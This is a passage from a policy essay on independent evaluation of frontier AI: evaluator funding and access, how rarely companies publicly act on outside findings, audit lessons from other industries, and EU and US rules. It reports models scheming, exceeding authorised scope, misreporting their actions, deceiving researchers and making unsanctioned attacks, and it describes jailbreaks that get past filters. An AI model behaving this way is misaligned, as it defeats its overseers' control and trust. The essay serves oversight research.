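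Some of the work can be done by people with less specialised knowledge. An accountant or a lawyer could check whether the company followed its release procedure, or whether an approval came before or after the tests. Recruiting them would ease the shortage and bring in people with fewer friends in the industry. According to EconoTimes, Irene Solaiman, who leads policy at Hugging Face, has stressed that expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access. Repeatable tests would also let newer evaluators build on the work of experienced ones.

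### Losing access

Even an evaluator that is solvent, well staffed and free of friendships with a company can hesitate to offend it. METR acknowledged in May that its need for good working relationships had shaped what it published. The OpenAI pilots create the same pressure. Transluce and OpenAI intend to follow the six-week pilot with a more complete assessment in early 2027 but have not settled the details, so Transluce will write its first report while OpenAI still controls the terms of the next assessment.

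Companies may also damage their own reputations by punishing an evaluator for criticism. OpenAI would attract suspicion if it dropped Transluce straight after a critical report, and Transluce could publish its account of what happened. This protection is strongest for well-known evaluators and in dramatic disputes. It is much weaker when a company politely narrows the scope of the next evaluation and blames a shortage of staff.

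Longer contracts would help, particularly if the company had to agree to the next assessment before it saw the results of the current one. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) calls for a larger change, an independent body to accredit and fund evaluators. It objects that safety claims still depend on companies' own tests or on assessors they have selected. With independent funding, evaluators could criticise a company without risking their income. But unless the body also had a say in who carried out each assessment, the company could still choose the accredited evaluator it expected to be most lenient.

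## Whether companies act on what outsiders find

An evaluator with secure funding and good access can still change nothing if the company ignores its findings. In November 2026, Stephen Casper, Kunal Singh, Max Kamachee and Jonas Raedler of Harvard's Belfer Center published a count of how often AI companies had publicly acted on outsiders' findings. They found a public response to about one serious finding in seven.

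### How the study counted responses

The Belfer Center team gathered 449 evaluation reports that government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations had published between March 2023 and August 2026, and extracted 1,120 distinct findings about frontier models. Many such findings call for no response. For example, it is useful to know that open-weight models trail closed ones by several months, but no developer can close that gap.

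The team classed 211 findings as adverse. Each rested on empirical evidence, concerned an identifiable model or developer, and pointed to a credible safety hazard. The team judged hazards by the developers' own public safety frameworks, so a company can't easily reply that it never committed to addressing them. Of these findings, 179 also met the team's preset criteria for significant risk.

The researchers then looked for a specific and proportionate response to each outside finding. The company had to have taken a particular measure, such as changing the model, adding a safeguard or restricting access. It also had to have documented the measure publicly and explicitly credited the finding. If an evaluator published a jailbreak, for example, an announcement that the company had retrained a filter because of it would count. A statement that the company takes safety seriously would not, nor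 would a note that it had improved its filters that month.

| Category | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| All findings | 1,120 | |
| Adverse findings | 211 | 19% of all findings |
| Findings of significant risk | 179 | 85% of adverse findings |
| Significant risks with a qualifying response | 25 | 14.0% of significant risks |
| Significant risks without one | 154 | 86.0% of significant risks |
| Adverse findings with documented policy uptake | 40 | 19% of adverse findings |
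| Adverse findings that led to binding action | 1 | 0.5% of adverse findings |

Policymakers took up 40 of the 211 adverse findings, but only one case involved binding action. This is partly because, for most of the period, few governments had the legal power to order a developer to change a model.

One paper finds limited public evidence that developers respond to outside findings consistently, in ways that others can attribute and verify. It compares AI evaluators with oversight bodies in industries such as food, drugs and finance, and recommends formal procedures for responding to findings and following them up.

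### What a missing response can mean

Companies probably fixed some of the 154 problems without saying so. Attackers can learn from a public notice which weakness to look for in products that still have it, and a company facing lawsuits may not want to admit a fault.

A company may also announce a fix without crediting the outsider. Before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, AISI found that the model made more unsanctioned attacks in simulations than its predecessors. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for the launch describes much stronger protections against harmful cyber actions, but attributes them to the model's cyber capability. AISI's work might have influenced those protections, and they might also reduce the problem it found, but a researcher who had only OpenAI's explanation could not count them as a response to AISI.

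Hidden fixes would have to be common for companies to have acted on a majority of the 179 findings. They would need to have dealt with at least 65 (42%) of the 154 findings that have no qualifying public record. Nobody outside the companies can rule that out.

The result also depends on judgements about severity and proportion that a company may reasonably dispute. At Google DeepMind, outside testers choose their own methods, but company staff rate the severity of the results and write the reports, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025). A company could therefore rate a finding as minor even though the Belfer team considered it significant. Some findings are also hard to act on. A developer can't repair copies of an open-weight model that people have already downloaded, and it may prefer to fix a problem in its next model instead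 of one it is about to retire. Companies had also had only a few months to respond to findings from the summer of 2026.

The researchers have a stake in the question too. Casper also co-wrote the argument by Charnock and colleagues for wider outside access, and evidence that companies rarely respond strengthens the case for new rules. Setting the risk criteria in advance limits how much such views could influence the count. Having researchers without a position in the debate reclassify a sample of the findings would be a stronger check. The companies could also correct any undercount, since they know what they changed.

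Other gaps in the data could make companies look better or worse than they are. The study starts from published findings, so it can miss those that contracts keep secret. Excerpts that OpenAI has published from its agreements treat the outputs of unreleased models as confidential, along with any work an evaluator does using them. If an evaluator finds a flaw before release, the public may never learn of the flaw or whether OpenAI fixed it. One excerpt lifts most confidentiality duties after two years, except for trade secrets, so some of these cases could still become public.

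The 25 recorded responses may also include fixes that didn't work, so the study's 14% is not a good estimate of effective action, or even a firm minimum.

This uncertainty makes it hard to estimate the value of a second check. In the earlier invented example with correlated errors, outside testing removed 35% of the unaddressed danger if the company acted on every finding. If the company acted on only 14% of findings, testing would remove about 5%. The same evaluator could remove seven times as much of the danger at one company as at another, and the public record doesn't show which companies act on more of the findings.

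There is even less public evidence about Chinese developers. China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026) describes a study by the research firm SemiAnalysis of 857 models from nine companies. Only 31 models had a published safety result that the researchers could match to them, and only nine of those had one by launch. The companies may have tested many more in private, but outsiders can't trace how a company responded to results it didn't publish.

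### Cases in which companies made changes

Some companies have described changes they made because of outside work. In September 2025, OpenAI reported that CAISI had found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent that could have let an attacker control the computer systems available to the agent during a user's session. OpenAI said it fixed them within one business day. The same month, Anthropic reported that government testers had built a universal jailbreak that encoded harmful exchanges to get them past Anthropic's filters. The company said it had redesigned its safeguards to deal with that class of attack instead of blocking only the one method.

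Both accounts describe a specific change and credit the outsiders, as the Belfer definition requires. They also suggest that outside testing is most likely to have an effect when it finds a security flaw, which is easy to demonstrate, clearly hurts the company if someone exploits it, and can be fixed without delaying a product. None of this is true of a finding that a model deceives its users or that a company has set a threshold too high.

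The effect of Apollo Research's work on Claude Opus 4 in 2025 is harder to judge. Apollo tested an early version and found so much scheming that it advised Anthropic not to release that version, even internally. Anthropic released a later version and said that further training had largely fixed the problem. But Anthropic's own tests had also found the underlying fault, an excessive willingness to follow harmful instructions. Apollo's advice may have added urgency, but Anthropic might have made the same changes without it.

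OpenAI reportedly repaired its monitoring of internal agents after the investigation by METR and Redwood Research. The repairs would be valuable because they affect models the public never sees, but METR has not verified them. The outside review of gpt-oss is the best documented of these cases. OpenAI acted on half of its recommendations, but the review changed only a test, not the model, its safeguards or the decision to release it.

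These accounts show that companies sometimes act on what outsiders tell them. They can't show how often, because a developer is more likely to publicise a quick repair than a warning it overruled.

### Releases that OpenAI delayed or cancelled

The clearest recent changes to releases followed OpenAI's own tests. In August 2026, OpenAI paused parts of its work on GPT-6 Astra after determining that the model might reach the "critical" level in its safety framework, at which a model can find and exploit unknown flaws in well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. Axios, in *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026), called this possibly the first public example of a frontier developer slowing a model specifically because of cyber concerns. Axios later reported in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) that OpenAI added safety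 testing and released the model on 3 September, limiting the strongest cyber abilities to a small group of trusted testers.

OpenAI went further with its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra. It had planned to launch the model in ChatGPT and its coding agent Codex in October, but news organisations reported in late September that it had cancelled the release after internal tests. Kanchwala reports in *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* that OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model had done worse than its predecessor on two evaluations, one of whether it stayed within the scope users had authorised and one of how it reported its actions. Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, adds that the model had tried to deceive OpenAI's researchers. These faults were especially serious because OpenAI expected the model to do more complex work with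 less human help.

The cancellation is good evidence that a developer will sometimes drop a planned product because of a safety test, but it is not evidence about outside evaluation. Internal testers see a model earlier, and they work for the people who can stop its release. They also do most of the testing. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* traced the 519 evaluations cited in 75 developers' system cards and found that 68% were internal.

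Outsiders also can't tell how consistently OpenAI applies the standard that GPT-6.1 Astra failed, because they don't know whether earlier models produced similar results and went on sale anyway. GPT-6.1 Astra was never released publicly, so an evaluator who had tested it under the agreements OpenAI published in 2025 would have needed permission to reveal its outputs. A company can therefore announce that it has stopped a dangerous model while withholding most of the evidence about it.

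### A record that would answer the question

Much of the uncertainty in the Belfer study comes from having to reconstruct events from scattered announcements. Evaluators and developers could avoid this by keeping a register of findings. Each entry would need a numbered finding, a reply from the company by a fixed date, and a retest. The table shows a possible entry for an invented case.

| Part of the entry | Who supplies it | Invented example |
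|---|---|---|
| Finding | Evaluator | No. 14: one jailbreak gets answers to 36 of 40 prohibited cyber requests on a named version of the model |
| Severity | Evaluator and company, separately | Evaluator: high. Company: medium |
| Earlier knowledge | Company | Did not know of the flaw before the report |
| Reply, due within 30 days | Company | Accepts the finding and will retrain its filter |
| Retest | Evaluator | The original jailbreak now fails on all 40 requests, but a reworded version works on 12 |
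| Status | Evaluator | Partly fixed |

With the number, readers can follow one finding across several documents and versions of a model. Recording what the company already knew would help separate cases like Apollo's, where the developer had found the same fault, from cases where the company acted because of the outsider's finding. A company could misstate what it knew, but an embedded evaluator could check its answer against the dates of internal tests.

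A company could be required to reply to a finding without being required to fix the problem. It could dispute the finding, or accept the risk and explain why. Human rights research offers a precedent for studying such replies. According to *Company Responses to Human Rights Reports*, Stanley Cohen sorted governments' reactions to these reports in 1996 into denial, attacks on the critic and partial acknowledgement, but apparently had no data to count them. Companies' reactions became measurable after 2005, when the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre began to collect their replies. A similar collection for AI would let researchers distinguish reasoned refusals from silence, which the Belfer figures combine.

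The retest is the most important part for safety. In the invented entry, the company blocked the original jailbreak as promised, but an attacker could get around the fix by rewording the prompt. If the register ended with the company's reply, readers would think the problem was solved.

A public list of working jailbreaks would help attackers. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) proposes giving different readers different amounts of detail. The company and a body that oversees the evaluators would receive the full findings, so the body could hold the company to its corrective action. A business using the model would learn what affected its own use, and anonymous summaries would describe failures that recur across evaluations. The public version of each entry could give the severity, status and dates but leave out the method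 of attack.

Anonymous summaries alone would not be enough, because customers could not tell which company had left a serious flaw unfixed. GovAI favours detailed public reports that include recommendations and the developer's responses, so that readers can judge whether the proposed action is adequate. It also warns that a clause letting a developer withdraw from an assessment can keep adverse findings from being published. A register could reduce that risk if the evaluator opened an entry as soon as it reported a finding, and the entry stayed open when the company withdrew.

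The register should also accept findings from people who have no contract with the developer. *FLARE-AI* (2026), a paper on reporting flaws in AI systems, calls contracted testing "second-party" and reserves "third-party" for independent work. It argues that policy discussions overlook independent researchers, who are far more numerous and can respond quickly to new problems. By that definition, several evaluators now working under agreements with developers are closer to second parties. Independent researchers would probably submit more weak or duplicate reports, so someone would have to sort them.

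Developers could start by noting which outside findings led to changes in the documents they already publish. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), for example, has a dated change log. Six days after the release, OpenAI added that the absence of observed failures did not establish that the model was reliable in every setting. OpenAI could, with little effort, add the reference number of any outside finding that prompted a change.

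A company that has sole control of the log could still omit unwelcome findings from it. Evaluators can guard against this by publishing how many findings they have submitted, even when they can't describe them. If an evaluator says it submitted twelve findings and the company's log lists ten, anyone can ask the company about the other two.

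## What auditing in other industries shows

A developer that chooses its evaluators, limits their access and decides how to respond to their findings controls much of what outsiders learn. In many older industries, companies also hire and pay their own auditors. In one case, economists changed this arrangement for a randomly chosen half of the companies and measured the difference.

### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

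In 1996 the High Court of Gujarat, an industrial state in western India, introduced yearly environmental audits for factories likely to pollute heavily. Each factory hired and paid an audit firm, which visited three times a year, measured air and water pollution, and reported to the state regulator. Under the rules, audit teams needed a new certificate every two years, no firm could audit a plant for more than three years in a row, and a firm could lose its certificate for false reports.

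Regulators, auditors and factories all agreed that the reports were unreliable. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) on average for an audit. At a typical textile plant, the required measurements alone would have cost the auditor more than that, so many auditors were evidently skipping some of them.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, describe a two-year experiment with the regulator. It covered 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat. About half kept the old system, and the rest moved to a new one with four changes:

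- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and leave a small profit.
- Engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, the more accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

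Near the end of the second year, the colleges also rechecked a sample of the plants under the old system, without warning the auditors that this might happen. The researchers could then compare the auditors' reports with the colleges' measurements at the same plants.

| Share of readings within the legal limit | Plant chose and paid the auditor | New system |
|---|---|---|
| According to the auditors | 85% | 67% |
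| According to the rechecks | 56% | 62% |
| Difference | 29 points | 5 points |

The new system therefore removed about 80% of the false reports of compliance. Under the old system, auditors reported airborne dust readings between 75% and 100% of the limit at 73% of plants. The rechecks found only 19% of plants in that range and 59% above the limit. If factories had been cleaning up just enough to pass, the rechecks would have shown the same cluster just below it. The auditors had apparently made up numbers that would pass without attracting attention.

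Some auditing firms worked under both systems at once, including 15 of the 34 active in the second year. The same firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading within the limit at a plant the researchers had assigned to it than at a plant that had hired it. So even if better auditors volunteered for the new system, that doesn't explain the result.

#### What happened to the pollution

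About six months after the last audits, the researchers measured pollution at plants under both systems and found it was 0.21 standard deviations lower under the new one. Water pollution was 0.30 standard deviations lower, while the difference in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. A few extremely dirty plants under the old system account for part of the overall difference, and capping the highest readings reduces the estimate to between 0.11 and 0.14. The researchers think those readings were genuine because the same plants had long records of violations.

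The share of readings within the limit hardly changed, because nearly all the improvement came from the worst polluters. These plants probably responded most to accurate reports because the regulator was most likely to punish them severely. Closure warnings and orders to cut off the electricity made up less than 10% of the regulator's actions when a plant exceeded a limit by less than half, but more than 70% when its pollution was above ten times the limit.

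The researchers introduced the changes as a package, so the experiment can't show how much each one contributed. They argue that each would have been weak alone. Auditors still benefit from a reputation for leniency if plants choose them, even when someone rechecks their work. If nobody rechecks it, an auditor can keep a higher fee and go on inventing numbers. Reported pollution at plants in the new system jumped just as the accuracy bonus began, which is some separate evidence for the bonus, but other things could have changed at the same time.

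Duflo and colleagues tentatively estimate the extra cost at $1,300 per plant and the benefit from cleaner air and water at $7,300. They warn that two years may be too short to reveal new forms of cheating, such as collusion between auditors and the people who recheck their work.

### Credit ratings that borrowers pay for

AI evaluators rarely produce a number as easy to check as a dust reading. Credit ratings are a closer comparison, because they are judgements about what might go wrong. A rating agency estimates how likely a borrower is to repay its debts, and the borrower usually pays for the rating.

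Duflo and colleagues cite two studies from 2011 that suggest this payment affects the result. Griffin and Tang studied one rating agency's assessments of collateralised debt obligations, which are investments built from bundles of loans. The team that monitored existing ratings was more accurate than the team that dealt with clients, and the gap between their assessments predicted later downgrades. Strobl and Xia compared two agencies' ratings of the same companies, where the companies paid one agency and investors paid the other. The ratings differed more when the agency that the companies paid seemed to have more business at stake.

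Neither study was an experiment, and companies that bring an agency more business may differ in other ways. But a conflict of interest would produce this pattern, even if analysts falsified nothing and only resolved uncertain points in the client's favour. In a milder case, METR admits that it left out some unflattering claims about companies, partly to protect its working relationships with them.

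American reforms mostly let companies keep choosing who checks them. In 2008, New York's attorney general agreed with rating agencies that clients would pay up front, which makes it harder for a client to withhold a fee over a poor rating, but the client can still go elsewhere next time. A 2002 law created a non-profit body that decides who may audit public companies' accounts, investigates auditors and fines them. Three former heads of the US securities regulator wanted companies to change auditors regularly, but Congress did not require it. Brundage and colleagues propose a similar "auditor of auditors" for AI, along with standard contract terms to stop companies from shopping for a favourable evaluator.

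### Boeing and the 737 MAX

Removing the fee does not help much if the regulator relies on the company to do the checking. *The Watchtower Imperative* (2026) cites aviation as a precedent for independent oversight of AI, but the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has long authorised employees of aircraft makers to carry out parts of the safety certification on its behalf. The makers have more engineers than the FAA and know their designs better. AI developers do most of their own testing for the same reasons.

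Boeing employees did much of this work for the 737 MAX. The aircraft had new software that could push its nose down in response to a single faulty sensor. Two crashes, in October 2018 and March 2019, killed 346 people. In a 2021 settlement with US prosecutors, Boeing admitted that two of its pilots had deceived the FAA about the software. Boeing had changed the software during development so that it could act in more situations, but the FAA officials who decided what pilots needed to learn did not know about the change.

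The FAA could have refused to certify the aircraft, but it lacked the information that would have given it reason to. An AI evaluator faces the same danger when a developer changes a model after the test, or when the developer's staff decide how serious an outsider's findings are.

The case suggests that a company that does part of the checking should have to report late design changes to somebody outside who understands them. It doesn't show that delegation usually makes flying less safe, because it involves only one aircraft, and air travel became much safer over the decades in which the FAA delegated work.

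### Supervisors inside banks

Amodei cites bank supervision as the precedent for embedded evaluators. 凤凰网's *Anthropic提议引入“银行式监管”，专家：评估员无权叫停AI* (2026), a Chinese news report based on CNBC's coverage, includes a comparison of the two by Julie Andersen Hill, a banking law specialist at the University of Wyoming. She explains that examiners at large American banks work on the premises and can use internal systems and question staff. They can also order a bank to stop a line of business, limit its growth or change its managers, and in extreme cases can close it. Amodei's evaluators would have similar access but could only investigate and report. If a company chooses its evaluators, controls what they see and can ignore them, Hill thinks they look much like an internal compliance department.

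Albert Ziegler, who leads AI work at the security company XBOW and has tested unreleased models, agrees that evaluators have no veto. But they can record a risk the developer has missed, which forces the developer to make an informed decision before release. Hill's comparison slightly understates their influence, because a compliance department does not normally publish its findings.

Even examiners with legal powers can fail. *Is Bank Supervision Fit for Purpose?* (Tarullo, 2026) begins with Silicon Valley Bank, Signature Bank and First Republic, which regulators closed in spring 2023. They were three of the four largest bank failures in US history by assets, unadjusted for inflation. The Federal Reserve's review of Silicon Valley Bank found that its supervisors had not fully appreciated the bank's weaknesses and had been too slow to make it fix the ones they found. The bank still had 31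 unresolved supervisory warnings when it collapsed.

Some of the trouble may come from capture, in which supervisors come to share the views of the companies they supervise. Hill notes that critics often accuse supervisors of this after a crisis, but accusations made in hindsight are weak evidence. A review that the Federal Reserve Bank of New York commissioned from the finance professor David Beim in 2009 provides more direct evidence because it drew on interviews with the New York Fed's own staff. It described examiners as too deferential to the banks, on which they depended for information. The review did not measure how much this deference affected their decisions, and slow procedures or poor judgement could also explain what happened at Silicon Valley Bank.

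Bank examiners can become deferential even though the bank can't dismiss them and they have a legal right to the information they need. Embedded AI evaluators have neither protection, so the comparison is worrying for AI. Rotating evaluators would reduce the risk of deference, but each new team would need time to learn how the company works.

Continuous supervision is also expensive. Hill points out that large banks can absorb the cost more easily than small competitors, so supervision can protect the companies it is meant to restrain. Critics of Anthropic and OpenAI suspect them of wanting this protection from competitors.

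### How AI evaluators compare with other oversight bodies

On-site inspection is common outside banking. GovAI lists nuclear power, meat production, and food and drug manufacturing among the industries that use it. The Belfer Center team that counted company responses also compared AI evaluators with established oversight bodies in food, drugs, energy, transport and finance. They concluded that formal procedures for access, response, remediation, verification and follow-up could help AI companies handle outside findings more consistently. The table lists these procedures alongside examples from Gujarat and American banking.

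| Procedure | Example from an older field | Frontier AI evaluators |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Bank examiners can see internal systems and question staff | The company agrees to access and can refuse requests |
| Response | A plant in Gujarat must answer a formal citation | Companies documented a specific response to 14% of significant findings |
| Remediation | The regulator can have a plant's electricity cut off | The company usually decides whether to fix a problem |
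| Verification | Colleges repeated 20% of auditors' readings in the experiment | METR has not verified OpenAI's repairs to its internal monitoring |
| Follow-up | Plants owe a new audit every year | The company usually decides whether an evaluator returns |

The Belfer comparison is about how oversight bodies work, so it doesn't establish that these procedures made food or flying safer. Silicon Valley Bank failed even though its supervisors had access and procedures for following up their warnings, so oversight also depends on people willing to enforce those procedures on time.

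### Which lessons apply to AI

The lesson about choosing and paying auditors probably applies to frontier AI too. When companies pick their own evaluators, a reputation for leniency is valuable even to evaluators who charge no fee. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* reports that some outside evaluators receive money from developers they help evaluate.

The size of the effect in Gujarat is a poor guide to AI evaluation, though, because auditors there were fabricating data and there is no comparable evidence against AI evaluators. AI evaluations are more likely to be too narrow in scope or to report findings in softened language, and nobody has measured how often either happens.

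Random assignment would also be harder in AI than in Gujarat, where 42 audit firms took part in the first year and more wanted to join the new system than it needed. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* argues that no institution has yet evaluated frontier AI at scale. A lottery among all evaluators might assign biologists to investigate a model's hidden aims. An independent body could instead draw at random from the few teams qualified for a particular subject and pay them from a common fund. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments where an auditor needs time to learn a client's business, which would suit audits of AI developers.

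Rechecking depends on repeatable measurements. The engineering colleges measured the same pollutants at the same places with the same methods. A second AI team could similarly test a fixed version of a model with the same software, but the two teams could still get different scores if they elicited the model's capabilities differently. Paying evaluators a bonus for agreement would then be a mistake, because it would encourage them all to use the same tests. It would be better to reward work that another team can reproduce and have someone investigate when results differ.

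AI also lacks most of the settled standards that make other audits easy to interpret, which would be a problem even for an honest, well-paid evaluator. Gujarat's limit for dust was 150 milligrams per cubic metre of air, while AI companies often use thresholds such as "meaningful uplift". NTIA, a US government agency that advises on technology policy, warns of a similar problem in *Learning from Other Models*. When auditors of companies' environmental and social records combine many factors and use different standards, their results may not be comparable or easy to act on.

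The power to penalise matters just as much. In Gujarat, better information reduced pollution mainly where a severe penalty was likely. A warning about an unlikely AI catastrophe may likewise change little unless somebody can penalise the company for ignoring it.

Authority over a product's launch is not enough either because, as Brundage and colleagues warn, later changes can make an audit's conclusions misleading within days or weeks. Regulators can neglect this even for medical devices, which are more heavily regulated than most software. According to *The Watchtower Imperative*, only 9% of the AI-based tools registered with the US Food and Drug Administration have a plan for monitoring once they are in use.

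## What governments can require and check

The European Commission can demand the recall of an AI model, a power comparable to that of Gujarat's regulator, which could have a factory's electricity cut off after a bad audit. British and American authorities mostly depend on developers' cooperation. The American state laws passed so far require large developers to publish safety documents and report serious incidents, but not to be audited.

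### The European Union

The EU's AI Act sets binding duties for companies that offer general-purpose AI models in Europe, and a voluntary Code of Practice describes one way to meet them. Companies may also show compliance by other methods (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Overview of the Code of Practice*, 2025). Meta announced in July 2025 that it would not sign the Code.

The safety chapter of the *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) requires a company that signs to test its most capable models and have independent external evaluators test them too. The company appoints the evaluators. They need expertise in the particular risk, experience of testing models and good security, and must agree to protect any commercial secrets they see. The company must not store or analyse their tests without permission.

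Where appropriate, the access includes the model's internal activity, its chain of thought and the version with the fewest safeguards. The Code describes at least 20 business days as suitable for most tests. But Charnock and colleagues object that the Code does not specify what "appropriate" access means in practice. A developer that offers black-box access and an evaluator who asks for white-box access could both believe they are following it.

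Two exceptions let a company skip outside testing. One is for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than an older one that either went through the full process or was on sale before the chapter came out. Apart from trivial differences, the new model must score no higher on simple benchmarks, and the company must not know of any other change that would materially raise the risk. A developer's next flagship model will rarely qualify, so the exception should mainly cover minor updates. But the company makes the comparison itself, and simple benchmarks could miss a change in behaviour such as GPT-6 Astra's greater tendency to attack outside systems.

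The other exception applies when a company searches early for qualified evaluators, for example through a public call lasting 20 business days, but fails to appoint any. It must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. A search could fail because evaluators are scarce, even if the company tries hard, or because the company offers poor terms.

After a bad result, the company is still the first to decide whether the risk is acceptable. It reports to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that oversees general-purpose models. The office nearly had a larger role in routine testing. The Decoder's *EU AI Office proposes external testing for large scale models* reported that the Code's first draft named the office as a possible tester of models before their release.

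Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce the Act by requesting information, obtaining access to models and recalling them. Article 92 also lets it appoint independent experts to evaluate a model, so a developer may face an evaluator it did not choose. These powers give companies a reason to take the Code's outside tests seriously, but the Commission has had them for only four months.

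### California and New York

California's main law on frontier AI, SB 53, took effect in January 2026, and New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect in January 2027. According to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*, the two laws have identical requirements for safety frameworks and transparency reports. Large developers must explain how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risk and how far outside evaluators were involved with each new model. A developer could comply by truthfully reporting that no outsider had tested the model.

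MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* reports that New York's original bill required large developers to hire third-party auditors, but an amendment removed the requirement. The final law also omits whistleblower protections that earlier drafts contained.

The RAISE Act can give a company's promises legal force. The final text, in New York State Assembly's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), lets the attorney general seek up to $1 million if a large developer breaks its own safety framework, and up to $3 million for each later violation. The same penalties apply to materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the company made them reasonably and in good faith. If a company promises in its framework to have an outside test before every release, skipping the test becomes illegal. This protects the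 public, but it also gives companies a reason to leave that promise out of their frameworks.

The penalties are small for companies of this size. The law defines a large developer as one with more than $500 million in yearly revenue, so the maximum penalty for a first violation is less than 0.2% of that revenue. California's *SB 53* also provides for a civil penalty, which the state's attorney general enforces.

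California passed two more laws in September 2026, both about auditors. SB 813 requires a state agency to publish criteria by January 2028 for designating "independent verification organizations", which developers do not have to hire. According to the text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), these organisations may accept a market-rate fee from the company they assess, but not one that depends on the result. They must report to the state each year on their methods and on changes to their funding, but they do not have to report what they found at any company.

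The other law, AB 1405, creates a public register of auditors. CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) explains that from January 2029 only registered auditors may carry out a "covered" audit. SB 813 defines this as an audit that checks the controls a company needs to comply with state law. Much of METR's and Apollo Research's work may fall outside this definition, because no state law requires the tests they run.

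Registered auditors must not discuss a job with a company while they are auditing it. An earlier version of the bill would also have barred them from joining the company for 12 months afterwards, which would have dealt better with auditors who hope to be hired later. The state can remove an auditor from the register for breaking the rules and refer the case for prosecution or other enforcement. A developer that ignores an audit's criticisms does not break either of the two new laws.

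California may add to its requirements. Governor Gavin Newsom asked a group of experts to advise on whether frontier developers should have to admit embedded evaluators, according to *‘Evaluators’ Are Supposed to Keep AI From Killing Us All. No Pressure* (2026), a CalMatters story published by Lost Coast Outpost. The group was also due to recommend, in November, whether the state should define what counts as an adequate AI audit.

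### The federal order and the government institutes

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), on 2 June 2026. It tells security agencies to create a classified test of AI models' cyber abilities. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers may then give the government up to 30 days' access to a covered model before they share it with other "trusted partners", such as operators of critical infrastructure. The order does not authorise compulsory licensing or approval.

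The American order's 30 days is about as long as the EU Code's 20 business days, but the American figure is a maximum. The order's tests cover only cyber abilities, so they could miss a model that deceives its developer or helps someone make a biological weapon. The order does not mention CAISI, and it gives CAISI's parent agency, NIST, only a consulting role.

The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, leaving nobody outside the agency to catch mistakes. It suggests that federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, assess the models, while government agencies keep the final decision. These centres have secure facilities and do not depend on AI companies for money, but they might hesitate to contradict the government agencies that fund them.

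CAISI gets access to models through agreements with individual developers. In the first of these, which NIST announced in August 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to give the institute access to major new models before and after release. Britain's AISI, which is part of a government department, also works by agreement and has no legal power to demand a model. Both institutes choose their own staff and tests, so a developer can't replace them with a friendlier team, but it can limit or refuse access.

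| Rule or institution | Who chooses the evaluator | Access the developer owes | What can follow a bad result |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice (voluntary) | Developer | Adequate access, information and time | Developer decides whether the risk is acceptable |
| EU AI Act | Commission, when it orders its own evaluation | Information and the model, on demand | Recall of the model |
| SB 53 and RAISE Act | Developer, if it uses one | None | Penalties if the developer breaks its own framework |
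| SB 813 and AB 1405 | Developer, if it wants an audit | None, unless a contract provides it | The audit may become evidence in court |
| Executive Order 14409 | Federal government | None, but up to 30 days if the developer agrees | The government asks for early access but can't stop a release |
| CAISI and AISI | The institute | Whatever the developer has agreed to | The institute reports the problem and the developer decides |

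### Three proposals in Congress

Three federal proposals would give the government much more power, but none is law. Hashim and colleagues compared them in early December 2026. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of frontier models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws.

Federal proposals differ in how much access to AI companies they would give evaluators. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would place government evaluators in the companies. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a developer released an advanced model, so developers would find it hard to refuse the regulator's questions. The regulator would have less leverage over a model that a company planned to use only internally. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal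 safety standards, so evaluators would have less to judge a model against.

Under any of the three, the government could block a model after a bad result. The MONITOR Act comes closest to the licensing that Trump's order avoids, because a model would stay off the market until the regulator approved it. The SAFE AI Act would also make developers liable when their models take unintended actions that harm other people, and would let the government limit how fast capabilities grow. But most of its measures would not start for 18 months, which is a long time given that OpenAI released one version of its Astra model, cancelled a second and released a third in the autumn of 2026 alone.

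### What only a public authority can add

Governments hold classified information about attackers and vulnerable systems that they can't share with most evaluators. They can also act on a dangerous finding without publishing it.

A discovery in cryptography shows how useful this can be. On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI said in a joint statement that each had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. Both had found them while testing unreleased models, and had told the US government first. They named no algorithms and withheld their methods. They saw no immediate threat to the public and said the weaknesses did not affect newer US standards designed to withstand quantum computers.

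Three days before the announcement, the NSA had urged operators of the most sensitive American networks to "immediately accelerate" their move to those standards. According to The Record's *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat*, the US had briefed Britain's cybersecurity agency, which confirmed that the discovery was new and valid and concerned algorithms in current use.

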